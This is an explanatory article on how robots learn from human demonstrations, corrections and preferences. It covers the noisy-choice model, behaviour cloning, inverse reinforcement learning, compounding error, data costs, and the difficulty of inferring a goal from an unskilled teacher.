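# Teaching robots by demonstration, correction and preference, and the limits of each

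## The three ways of teaching a robot, and who does the teaching

A person who wants a robot to behave in a certain way can program it or teach it. The three main ways to teach it are to perform the whole task for it to learn from (a demonstration), to change part of what it is doing while it acts (a correction), and to choose between behaviours it has shown (a preference). Demonstration came first and is still the standard method. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers moved from demonstrations to comparisons between behaviours, and then to many other signals, including physical corrections.

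In the earliest factory version of teaching by demonstration, a worker moved the robot through a series of positions and the robot repeated them. This works on an assembly line where identical parts arrive in the same places, but it is not much use in a kitchen, where objects move around. Hand-written code has the same problem. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) complain that specialists still program robots too often, even for tasks that a person could show more easily than describe in code.

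When a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it, a programmer can easily state where the cup starts and where it should end up. It is much harder to state how far the cup should stay from the laptop, how much it may tilt, and how long a detour is worth making for either. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) starts from this difficulty, that people often cannot write down a score that reliably leads to the behaviour they want. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), which uses a coffee-carrying arm as its example, notes that different users want different things, and that the same user may want something else tomorrow.

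### States, trajectories and rewards

A few terms recur in all of this work. The *state* is the situation at one moment. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022), it consists of the positions of the robot's joints and of the objects around it. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as turning each joint at a certain speed. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states from the start of the task to its end, which here is one complete way of getting the cup across the table. A *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next action.

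A *reward function* gives each state a score that stands for what the person wants, and the score of a trajectory is the sum over its states. Many methods build the score from *features*, which are measurable properties of behaviour. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) contains two that fit the example exactly. The laptop feature is zero as long as the robot's hand stays at least 0.3 metres from the laptop, measured horizontally, and it climbs to 0.3 as the hand comes directly overhead. The tilt feature is zero when the cup is upright and 1 when it lies on its side. Each feature gets a weight:

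reward = (laptop weight × laptop feature) + (tilt weight × tilt feature)

Both weights are negative, since both features measure something bad. Someone who worries about the laptop but doesn't much mind a few drops on the table has a large negative laptop weight and a small negative tilt weight. In the simplest set-up, the robot starts with the list of features and has to learn only the weights. Mehta and Losey don't assume the robot has this list. They train a neural network to produce the score, because a robot will eventually face a task whose features nobody thought to list.

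Whether a robot learns a policy or a reward function matters when its surroundings change. If someone moves the laptop, a robot with the right reward weights can plan a new path around it, but one that has only memorised the old motion may carry the coffee over the keyboard.

### What each kind of teaching looks like

In *kinesthetic teaching*, the person demonstrates the task by taking hold of the arm and guiding the cup all the way round the laptop, while the motors only cancel the arm's weight. The robot's joint sensors record the motion, which makes the data easy to feed into a learning algorithm, according to *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (2024), though a large arm can be too heavy for a person to guide. In *teleoperation*, the person controls the arm from a distance, with a joystick, for instance, or with hand movements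 that a sensor tracks. Vanc and colleagues recorded the robot's pose, the state of the gripper and the camera images whichever method their participants used. With either method, the person starts the exchange and has to perform the entire task.

A person can only correct a robot that can already attempt the task. Suppose a robot arm carrying a cup drifts towards a laptop, and the person pushes it aside for a second and lets go. Most robots that people can safely touch will give way and then return to their original path, so the person has to push again next time. Losey and colleagues argue that this wastes information, because people rarely push a robot for no reason, and the force is evidence that the robot has the wrong idea of the task. In Mehta and Losey's version, the robot stores the trajectory it was following together with the section the person changed, which is shorter than the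 full task. A person can also correct the robot by temporarily taking over the controls, which is called an *intervention*. With corrections too, the person starts the exchange, but only in reaction to something the robot did.

To teach by preference, a person chooses between motions the robot shows, such as one path across a table that cuts over the corner of a laptop and another that goes around it. The robot records the options and the choice, or a full ranking if it showed more than two. The person doesn't have to touch anything. Usually the robot starts the exchange and chooses which options to show. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes how an arm carrying coffee near a laptop generates pairs of trajectories that differ in whatever it is still uncertain about. Users can also volunteer a ranking of runs they have watched, which Mehta and Losey's system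 accepts.

### The noisy-choice model

To learn a reward function from any of this, the robot needs an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to what they want. The obvious one, that people always pick the best option, is too strong. Hands slip and attention wanders. Most researchers assume instead that people pick better options exponentially more often, but not always:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

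This is the *noisy-choice model*, also called the Boltzmann model. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", exp is the exponential function, and β (beta) measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. Dividing by the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options gives the probability.

Suppose the route around the laptop has a reward of 2, the route over it has a reward of 0, and β is 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, so the person picks the better route with probability 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%. With β at 0, the person picks each route half the time. With β at 3, the person picks the better route 99.8% of the time. For a given β, the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 12 and 10 would also give 88% when β is 1.

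The robot then uses the formula in reverse. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that the person cares about the laptop, with the rewards just given, and a 50% probability that the person doesn't care, so that both routes score the same. The person then picks the route around, which had an 88% chance if they care and a 50% chance if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they care rises to 64%. A second pick of the same kind raises it to 76%.

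Jeon and colleagues showed that the formula also covers demonstrations and corrections if one specifies the options the person was choosing from. For a preference, these are the options the robot presented. For a correction, they are all the pushes the person could have given, and for a demonstration, all the trajectories the person could have shown. The robot never sees these last two sets of options and has to assume them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong reward. For example, a user might guide the cup close to the laptop because the arm is stiff and she isn't strong enough to move it along a wider path. A robot that counts the wider path among her options will conclude that she did not want it.

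β causes trouble of its own. Ghosal and colleagues found that researchers tend to leave it at 1 or fix it at some other value for every kind of teaching, although guiding an arm through a task can be much harder than answering a question about it, and harder tasks produce more mistakes. If β is too high, the robot treats slips as wishes. Their advice, when nobody can measure it, is to guess low. The habit has lasted: in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), on training AI models from people's choices between their outputs, the Boltzmann model is still the standard account of human choice, and a fixed β is still the standard practice.

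### What "expert" means

The term "expert demonstrations", as roboticists use it, combines at least three kinds of expertise: knowing the task, being able to operate the robot, and knowing what a learning robot needs to be shown. Few people have all of them.

The study by Vanc and colleagues shows that people who know how to do a task can still have trouble operating a robot to do it. Eight people taught a robot arm to pick up a peg, touch a point with a measuring probe and wrap a cable round a fixture. They first did each task themselves with one hand, so they knew what it involved. When the robot replayed their demonstrations and failed, it was usually because a grasp slipped or the probe was badly aligned, and seldom because the person had misunderstood the goal. Wrapping the cable took about 24 seconds when people guided the arm by hand and over a minute when they used a joystick, partly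 because with the joystick they had to break one fluid movement into separate commands and think about which button to press next.

Poor choices about what to show a robot are harder to notice, because a demonstration can look perfect and still teach badly. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) tested this in simulation with scripted demonstrations of grasping and of inserting a peg. Some sets kept the path, the angle of contact and the timing consistent, while others varied one of the three. Policies that learned from the varied sets had success rates 70 percentage points lower on average. Every demonstration completed its task, so task success alone cannot explain the difference. They then gave ten novices practice with visual cues for path, grip and speed, while ten others practised the same amount without cues. After the cues were removed, robots that learned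 from the first group's demonstrations did 63 points better on average at handling blocks. The size of these gaps probably depends partly on the set-up, which used one learning algorithm and only 30 demonstrations per task. A robot with far more data might cope with more variety, or even need it.

*Combining Context Awareness and Planning to Learn Behavior Trees from Demonstration* (2021) describes kinesthetic teaching as intuitive and says the user needs no particular training. That seems fair for moving the robot's arm by hand, but it is too generous as a description of teaching. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) had already attributed the poor teaching common among novices to their not understanding how and what the robot learns.

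Robotics researchers can usually operate the robot and have a fair idea of what it needs to see. They can demonstrate everyday tasks such as carrying coffee, but not specialist ones such as fitting an artificial leg. Surgeons, therapists and other task specialists know the task, but usually don't know how to operate the robot or what it needs to see. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a study designed around people like this. Its participants are doctors, nurses and therapists who look after older adults, along with relatives, friends and neighbours, and none has a background in robotics or computer science. They bring the knowledge of care, and the researchers provide automated training and feedback to make up for their inexperience with robots.

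Paid operators now do much of the actual teaching. The demand for them comes largely from *vision-language-action models*, large pretrained policies that take in camera images and a written instruction and put out robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to a model called RT-2 and reports that a later one, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data, mostly from teleoperation. Newer models also learn from video of people doing things with their own hands, 20,000 hours of it in one case, which reduces the need for operators but doesn't remove it. The Los Angeles Times, in *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026), profiled Fernando Flores, who is not a barista but can spend eight hours a day steering a robot through pouring the same cup of coffee. In China, local governments have reportedly set up dozens of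 robot training centres, and according to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026), a Shanghai start-up employs hundreds of young workers who spend their days in virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons. These workers become skilled at operating robots, and with good instructions they may learn what makes a useful demonstration. Those skills are nearly enough for teaching a robot to pour coffee, but not for teaching it rehabilitation exercises.

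The remaining teacher is the end user, the person the robot serves or works beside, who typically has no practice in operating robots and doesn't know what a learning algorithm needs. If the task is a professional one, the end user may not know how to do it either. According to Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, the usual way to adapt a pretrained model to a new task or home is to collect hundreds of high-quality demonstrations, mostly by teleoperation, which everyday users can't provide. But they do know how they want things done in their own home, including how far the robot should stay from their laptop.

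## Demonstrations: what a robot learns from being shown a task

A demonstration gives the robot a recording of its sensor readings and of how the person moved it. The robot can learn from that recording in two main ways. In *behaviour cloning*, it trains a policy to copy the person's actions. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, it estimates the reward function the person was following. Behaviour cloning is much more common today and is the usual way to adapt a vision-language-action model to a new task.

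### Copying the actions

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) taught a small robot arm to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket while ignoring two red ones. The operator moved one arm by hand and a second arm followed it. Thirty times a second, a computer stored an observation (two camera images and six joint positions) with an action (the six joint positions to aim for next). Demonstrations lasted 17 seconds on average and produced about 500 of these pairs each, so 200 demonstrations produced about 100,000.

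Training breaks the demonstrations up and treats each pair as a separate exercise: given this observation, predict this action. As Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

sum over all recorded pairs of log π(action | observation)

Here π(action | observation) is the probability the policy assigns to the action the person took. A pair adds −0.1 to the sum if that probability is 0.9 and −4.6 if it is 0.01, so the biggest gains come from fixing the worst predictions. Joint angles vary continuously, so in practice these are probability densities. In the simplest version, training minimizes the squared distance between the predicted and recorded angles. After training, the robot feeds its current observation into the policy, carries out the resulting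 action, and repeats.

The formula doesn't refer to the ball or the basket, so a policy scores well by copying everything the person did, including things they never meant to show. Cowling's operator usually waited about 2.8 seconds before moving, and one kind of policy trained on these recordings rarely started moving. When Cowling cut the pauses, which made up 17% of the frames, the problem went away. The policy probably failed to start because most of the examples recorded at the starting position were of staying still, and a robot that stays still sees the same thing at the next step.

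### Working out the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the noisy-choice model and treats the demonstration as a near-best choice among all possible trajectories. In the version that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the probability of a trajectory is

P(trajectory | w) = exp(w · f) / Z(w)

The symbol f stands for the trajectory's feature totals, such as how long the cup was near the laptop and how far it tilted. The reward is w · f, the sum of these totals weighted by w. There is no separate β, because making all the weights larger has the same effect. Z(w) is the sum of exp(reward) over every possible trajectory. The robot looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable.

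The robot can adjust its weights step by step. At each step, it compares the feature totals in the demonstrations with the totals it would expect from someone with its current weights, then shifts the weights by a fraction of the difference. Suppose the person's path has a laptop total of 0 and a tilt total of 2, while the robot expects 3 and 1 on average. The differences are −3 and +1, so the robot makes the laptop weight more negative and the tilt weight slightly less negative. It repeats this until the totals match.

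Z(w) and the expected totals are hard to compute because both depend on all the possible trajectories. If an arm could make only ten different moves at each of 100 steps, there would be 10^100 trajectories to add up, and the sum changes whenever the weights change. Ziebart and colleagues found a faster method for problems where a computer can list all the states. It works backwards from the end and calculates, for each state, the combined value of all the ways to finish from there. The computer can then reuse that value for every trajectory that passes through the state.

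They used this on a map of Pittsburgh with over 300,000 road segments and more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers. The learned weights covered features such as road type and turns. On trips the model hadn't seen, its predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72% for a prediction based on travel time alone. Even here, they saved computing time by considering only a set of reasonably good routes.

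Nobody can list all the states of a robot arm, because its joints can take any angle in their range. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual workaround, which is to estimate Z from a sample of trajectories and correct for how likely the sampling method was to produce each one. The estimate is good only if the sample includes the attractive alternatives that the person passed over, and finding those nearly amounts to solving the task. Behaviour cloning takes much less work because it uses only what the person did.

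### How small errors grow

If a policy makes the right move 99% of the time and errors at different steps are independent, its chance of getting through a 100-step task without an error is 0.99^100, or 37%. For a task of about 500 steps, like picking up Cowling's green ball, the chance is under 1%.

Most single errors do little harm by themselves, but they can lead to more errors. Suppose the arm carrying the coffee drifts two centimetres towards the laptop. The person who gave the demonstrations never let it get there, so the policy has no example of what to do next and is more likely to make another error, which takes the arm even further from the demonstrated path. Researchers call this *compounding error*. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the problem back to 1988, when an early neural network learned to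 steer a van by watching a human driver. The driver stayed on the road, so the network had no examples of getting back onto it.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability of an error in the states that the demonstrations cover, let T be the number of steps, and suppose no step can cost more than 1. Then

extra cost compared with the expert ≤ T² × ε

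If a robot never recovers from its first error, the number of steps it loses can grow roughly with the square of the task's length, because a longer task gives it more chances to make that error and leaves more steps to ruin afterwards. With a 0.1% chance of error at each step (ε), this robot loses about 5 steps on average in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. A robot that always recovered at once would lose on average 0.1 steps in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one.

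Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, because on some tasks the cost does grow with the square of the task's length, T. They also show that the cost grows only in proportion to T if the policy is accurate in the states it reaches itself and a single error adds only a limited cost. To achieve this, they have the expert label those states while the robot practises.

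The quadratic bound counts each action as either right or wrong. That works for a choice between left and right, but a predicted joint angle is always off by some fraction of a degree, so every step of an arm's movement counts as wrong and the bound is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) found in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error in this case can grow exponentially rather than quadratically with the length of the task. For example, an error that grows by 5% per step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

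This can happen even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. The proof uses two machines that respond differently to the controls. Each has an expert whose corrections keep it steady but would make the other machine unstable, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which machine the robot has. Doing nothing would be safe on either machine, but then the robot wouldn't be copying the expert. The argument applies to every method that learns from demonstrations alone, including inverse reinforcement learning if the robot can't also practise.

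The result applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most a simple kind of random noise. It doesn't rule out *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and the robot carries out several of them before looking again, or *diffusion policies*, which generate actions by gradually removing random noise. In a simulation that Simchowitz and colleagues built to be difficult, plain behaviour cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and adding chunks of four or eight actions helped further. Plain cloning can also work if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. But in some systems where small disturbances grow by themselves, as they do when you balance a broom on your hand, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid errors that grow exponentially.

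Almost every large robot policy now uses action chunks, though researchers still disagree about why chunking works. Lazzati and colleagues found that on 90 simulated tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from a slightly old observation did at least as well as one that used chunks. That suggests the benefit doesn't come from committing to a sequence. They think it comes partly from relying less on observations that already contain the latest drift, and partly because a chunked policy behaves like several policies averaged together.

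In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested whether errors die out by themselves, as some of the theory assumes. On twelve simulated tasks, Goyal added a small error to one action and measured whether it grew or shrank over the next steps. In most places the change was too small or too uncertain to classify. Where it was clear, errors grew more often than they shrank, and letting the policy look again and replan rarely made a growing error shrink. Goyal concludes that robots need explicit training in recovery.

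Robots can still learn long tasks. Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, fine-tuned six vision-language-action models on a set of simulated tasks called LIBERO. With a full training set of about 430 demonstrations for ten short tasks, five of the six models succeeded 97–99% of the time on one group of tasks. On the group that chains several subtasks together, π0 dropped to 85%, but its successor, π0.5, reached 98%. The worst-case bounds are poor forecasts of how often a policy will fail, but they are more useful for explaining where it fails, which is often in situations the demonstrator never got into.

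### What even a skilled demonstrator leaves out

Better demonstrators make fewer mistakes, so their recordings contain fewer examples of how to recover from one. Researchers often remove more of these examples when they clean the data. *Imagining Recovery* (2026), a study of how robots can get back on track while working, recorded 100 demonstrations for each of three skills and threw out the flawed ones, so the robot never saw a collision or a displaced object in training. The study excluded these deliberately so that every test of recovery would be new to the robot, but a careful operator could easily produce the same kind of data by accident.

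*Evaluation-Guided Demonstration Refinement for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which describes the winning entry in a 2026 robot-learning competition, reports that some failed runs had reached states that ordinary demonstrations rarely cover. The team therefore set up failures deliberately, such as a gripper holding the wrong part of a bottle, and added demonstrations of recovering from them. They left out the actions that had created each failure so that the robot wouldn't learn to fail first. Their demonstrators were programs in a simulator. A person teaching a robot at home would have to guess what it was likely to get wrong and then set up that failure.

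This is probably compatible with the finding by Sun, Zhu and Howard that small, consistent sets of demonstrations teach better than varied ones. A recovery gives the policy an example where it had none, so it doesn't create the conflicting examples that come from showing several ways of doing the same thing from the same position.

Several goals can also fit the same demonstration. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, says that infinitely many reward functions could explain what an expert does. Ziebart and colleagues mention the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every trajectory equally good, including the demonstrated one. Their method handles this case, because a reward of zero doesn't make the demonstration more probable than the alternatives, but it can't separate features that always occur together. If the laptop always sits at the left edge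 of the table, a path that avoids the laptop also avoids the left edge, and the robot can divide the weight between the two in any proportion. It will carry coffee well until somebody moves the laptop to the right. A policy trained by behaviour cloning can pick up on the wrong cue in the same way. A demonstration with the laptop somewhere else would resolve the ambiguity, but the person has to notice the ambiguity first.

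The robot's body also limits what people can demonstrate. A human arm has seven joints and a hand with five fingers, while Cowling's robot has five joints and a gripper. Someone demonstrating through such a robot can show only what it can do, and usually performs the task worse than with their own hands. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) points out that inverse reinforcement learning assumes near-optimal demonstrations, which people rarely give because teleoperation is difficult, robots have many joints to control, and people can only attend to so much at once.

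Even a smooth demonstration can depend on something the robot can't sense. An operator standing beside the arm may see the far side of a cup, which the robot's cameras don't show. People also take time to react. Lazzati and colleagues could best predict the actions in human demonstrations from the observation ten steps earlier, which suggests that people were acting on what they had seen a moment before. Basic behaviour cloning pairs each action with what the robot sensed at that same moment, so some pairs are slightly mismatched.

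### When people don't want the robot to copy them

Even if none of these problems arises and the robot learns to do exactly what the person does, the person may not like it. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* Fifteen students drove a simulated course with a steering wheel and pedals. At a later session they rode as passengers in simulated autonomous cars with four driving styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that nobody would recognise their own drive from quirks of the simulator. They measured how defensive each style was using features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

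Participants preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four test tasks. Yet on every task, at least 80% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own. Depending on the task, between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. One participant complained that a car left more room than they would have, though the driving was their own.

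The study provides limited evidence because it had only fifteen participants, all students, who watched a projector and couldn't feel the car accelerate. Their preference for defensive driving also depended on the situation. It was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one of the others they preferred, on average, a more aggressive style than their own. Still, a later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), had broadly similar results. Only some people preferred a style like their own, and most preferred a passive one that adapted to traffic. However, only 47% said they had clearly noticed differences between the styles, so many of these preferences may be weak.

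The basic finding is plausible, because someone who trusts their own grip might pass their coffee straight over their laptop but still want a robot to go around it.

 

This is a hard limit for a robot that learns only from demonstrations. Although the driving was skilled and the recordings were accurate, a car that copied the driving perfectly would have driven in a way many of these passengers didn't want. Basu and colleagues conclude that robots need other kinds of input to learn how people want to be driven.

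### How many demonstrations, and at what cost

Newer models can learn a new task from fewer than the hundreds of demonstrations that Bıyık called usual, at least in simulation. In the LIBERO tests by Chand and Villa Floran, π0.5 succeeded 75% of the time on one group of ten short tasks after 25 demonstrations, or two or three per task. The older π0 reached only 63% with 50. Across all the tests, π0.5 needed between a fifth and a half as many demonstrations as π0.

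Newer models don't always learn more from a few demonstrations, however. With few demonstrations, Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 did better than both of its successors on three of the four groups of tasks. Larger models do seem to learn more from each demonstration. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a 552-billion-parameter model that needed only a fifth of the demonstrations to beat a 2-billion-parameter baseline on one group of short tasks. On long tasks, the larger model kept improving as the researchers added demonstrations.

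On a real arm, pretraining helped most when demonstrations were scarce. Cowling's version of π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40 attempts at the ball task with 12 demonstrations and 28 of 40 with 25, then stayed near 70% as more were added. ACT, a much smaller policy with no pretraining on robot data, succeeded in only 1 of 40 attempts with 12 demonstrations but 37 of 40 with 100.

Cowling kept the length of training fixed, so π0.5 may have needed longer to learn from the larger sets. The method of fine-tuning mattered even more than the number of demonstrations. π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts when Cowling adjusted less than 0.1% of its weights, which takes less memory, and in 130 of 200 when training could change all the weights in the part of the model that produces actions. All these results come from one task, one arm and one operator. Neither this study nor the LIBERO comparison includes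 the later model that Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) present in *π0.7*.

For a simple task, a few dozen demonstrations may be enough for a robot to succeed most of the time, and a hundred or so for it to succeed nearly every time. A hundred of Cowling's demonstrations take only 28 minutes to record, plus the time it takes to put the balls back.

The equipment has also become much cheaper. The parts for Cowling's arm cost a few hundred dollars. *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk* (Plappert, 2026) describes an industrial-grade arm with two cameras and teleoperation for under €5,000, before tax and computing costs. A tabletop system Plappert worked with at OpenAI around 2019 cost roughly ten times as much. Skilled operators' time remains expensive, especially for the thousands of hours of data used in pretraining.

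Companies are trying to reduce that expense by recording people without a robot. *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* ("For 120 yuan a day, I work as a 'teacher' for robots"; 钛媒体 [TMTPost], 2026) describes two ways. Workers can do a task with a handheld gripper that imitates a robot's and records the path of the movement, or they can wear a camera that films what they see. The gripper removes part of the mismatch between bodies because the person has to work with the same kind of hand as the robot. The camera doesn't reduce the mismatch, but it lets people work normally.

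People can record demonstrations with cheap cameras. According to *给人形机器人当老师，撑起一个百亿市场* (高泽, 2026), data collectors on a budget use sports cameras or head-mounted phones, and about 93–95% of the resulting data is usable. Six-camera rigs cost 3,000 to 8,000 yuan each and raise that to nearly 100%.

Filming is only a small part of the cost, though. An unnamed industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* estimated that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. This is only one person's estimate, but it suggests that processing uses up much of the money saved on robots and operators.

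The recordings also don't replace robot demonstrations altogether. EconoTimes reports that EgoScale, a project that found gains from pretraining on human video, also used matched demonstrations by humans and robots, followed by further training on robot data. Human recordings have made it cheaper to collect examples of people at work, but there is less evidence that they have reduced the cost of the final step, in which someone who knows the task has to show it on the robot that will do it.

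## When the end user does not know how to do the task

Suppose a woman looks after her father at home and wants a robot to help lift him out of bed. She has lifted him the same way every morning for two years. A therapist would use a different method, which takes longer but puts less strain on his shoulders. Nobody has ever shown her that method, so a robot that learns from her will see only her own, however carefully she demonstrates it.

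Her case is an example of a general argument against relying on end users' demonstrations:

1. Learning from demonstration assumes that the demonstrator does the task well, or nearly so.
2. Some tasks take professional knowledge to do well.
3. The end user often lacks that knowledge.
4. So a robot that learns from the end user will copy a poor method or infer the wrong goal.

Researchers usually assume a competent demonstrator. The noisy-choice model allows only for random mistakes, and behaviour cloning copies bad habits along with good ones. *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020) points out that learning from demonstration is difficult when showing the task takes a lot of expertise. It also mentions a method that learns from failed demonstrations by steering away from them, but someone has to recognise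 the failures, and the daughter thinks her lifts go fine.

Some tasks require much more professional knowledge than others. Carrying coffee requires none, lifting or bathing a frail person safely requires some, and surgery requires years of training.

It is less clear that end users lack knowledge of the task. Some family carers have had training, and many know things about the person they look after that no visiting professional does. Bıyık writes that everyday users can't give expert demonstrations, but mainly because they lack technical skill with robots, which is different from not knowing the task. Still, people can misjudge the effects of their choices even on fairly simple tasks. Wilde and colleagues asked people to draw traffic rules for a robot in an industrial building, such as one-way roads and areas to avoid, a job companies normally give to trained staff. They then offered routes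 that broke some of those rules but saved time. Nearly everyone accepted some of these routes, and after at most 20 choices the robot's performance had improved by 14% on average. Apparently many participants hadn't realised how much their rules would slow the robot down.

The two bad outcomes in the last step of the argument also differ in how much harm they do. A robot that copies A accurately treats the father about as well as his daughter does now. A robot that infers she wants speed may find a method that is faster and rougher than A. But if the robot infers that she wants him to be safe, and it knows enough about bodies, it could arrive at B and do better than its teacher.

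### What the lifts reveal about her goal

Suppose the robot considers two goals the daughter might have, with these rewards:

| Goal | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 | 0 |
| Her father's safety | 0 | 2 |

With β at 1, the noisy-choice model gives her an 88% chance of choosing A if she wants speed and a 12% chance if she wants safety. Under this model, choosing A five times in a row is about 22,000 times as likely if she wants speed as if she wants safety.

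That figure depends on β, and she may be less reliable than the robot assumes. The assumption most favorable to the safety goal is that she wants safety but picks a method at random, which gives A a 50% chance each time. The probability of her choosing A all five times is then 0.88⁵ (0.53) if she wants speed and 0.5⁵ (0.03) if she wants safety, which still favors speed by about 17 to 1. Random error can explain why someone who wants safety uses A occasionally, but it is a poor explanation for five uses in a row.

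The true explanation is that she mistakenly believes A is safer. If the robot allows for that mistake, a daughter who wants safety expects a reward of 2 for A and 0 for B, and she chooses A with a probability of 88%. A daughter who wants speed chooses A with exactly the same probability, so no number of lifts can separate the two explanations.

The robot's conclusion then depends on its initial assumptions. Suppose it starts with equal odds on the two goals and assumes that one in five people who want safety hold this mistaken belief. After five lifts, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of speed, and more lifts don't change them. If it had assumed that four in five such people are mistaken, the odds would have settled at 5 to 4.

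Other evidence could help. If the daughter switched to B after a therapist told her it was safer, that would be strong evidence that her goal is safety. The robot could also ask her what she is trying to achieve. But if she answered "I want him to be safe," the robot wouldn't learn from this that B is the way to keep him safe.

### Why watching more doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is very general. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all the person's skill, false beliefs and bad habits. The robot can observe only the policy π that results:

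p(R) = π

Even if a robot knew a person's policy π perfectly, and could predict what the person would do in any situation, it still couldn't work out their reward function R. For every possible reward function, there is some planner (a way of turning rewards into behaviour) that produces the observed behaviour. The simplest such planner ignores the reward and always outputs π.

Without further assumptions, acting cautiously doesn't guarantee the robot low regret either. Whatever the robot does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence. In the lifting example, the worst regret is 2, which occurs if the robot always uses A and the daughter wants safety, or always uses B and she wants speed. If it alternates between the two methods, its average regret is 1 under either goal, and no other mixture has a lower worst case.

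Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce the planner and the reward function. But some of the shortest programs correspond to absurd explanations. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. In another, she wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, for their own sake. Simplicity can't rule out the opposite of the truth either. If you reverse the sign of a person's reward function and also make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it gets, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer, so the daughter might want to hurt her father and consistently fail.

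Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are short, assuming a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. They support the conjecture informally, by arguing that human biases take a lot of information to describe. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

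The result is also less discouraging for engineers than it may sound, because they always build some assumptions into a robot. People often agree in their judgements of each other's wishes and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest that a few might be enough for a robot to infer the rest from data.

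The robot could infer much of the daughter's goal by assuming that people who care for a parent don't want to injure them. It would also need to know which mistakes carers tend to make, and that B is safer than A. A therapist knows both, but the daughter doesn't, so the robot would need another source for this knowledge even if it got her goal right.

### Estimating skill together with the goal

A robot can also try to estimate how skilled its teacher is. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, define expertise as the ability to choose actions that best serve one's own objective. They apply a version of the noisy-choice model to each action:

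P(action | state) ∝ exp(Q / temperature)

Q is roughly the total reward the person can expect from that action and everything that follows it. The temperature corresponds to 1/β, so a low temperature means high skill. Larger feature weights have the same effect as a lower temperature, so the temperature can indicate skill only if the weights have a fixed scale.

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues tried two ways of estimating the weights and the temperature. In the *discrete-set* method, the robot has a list of possible combinations and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each one after every demonstration. In the *optimisation-based* method, it starts from a random guess and keeps trying nearby values, tending to move towards those that fit the demonstrations better. The discrete-set method was about four times faster, but it can give poor estimates if no combination on the list is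 close to the person's actual weights and temperature.

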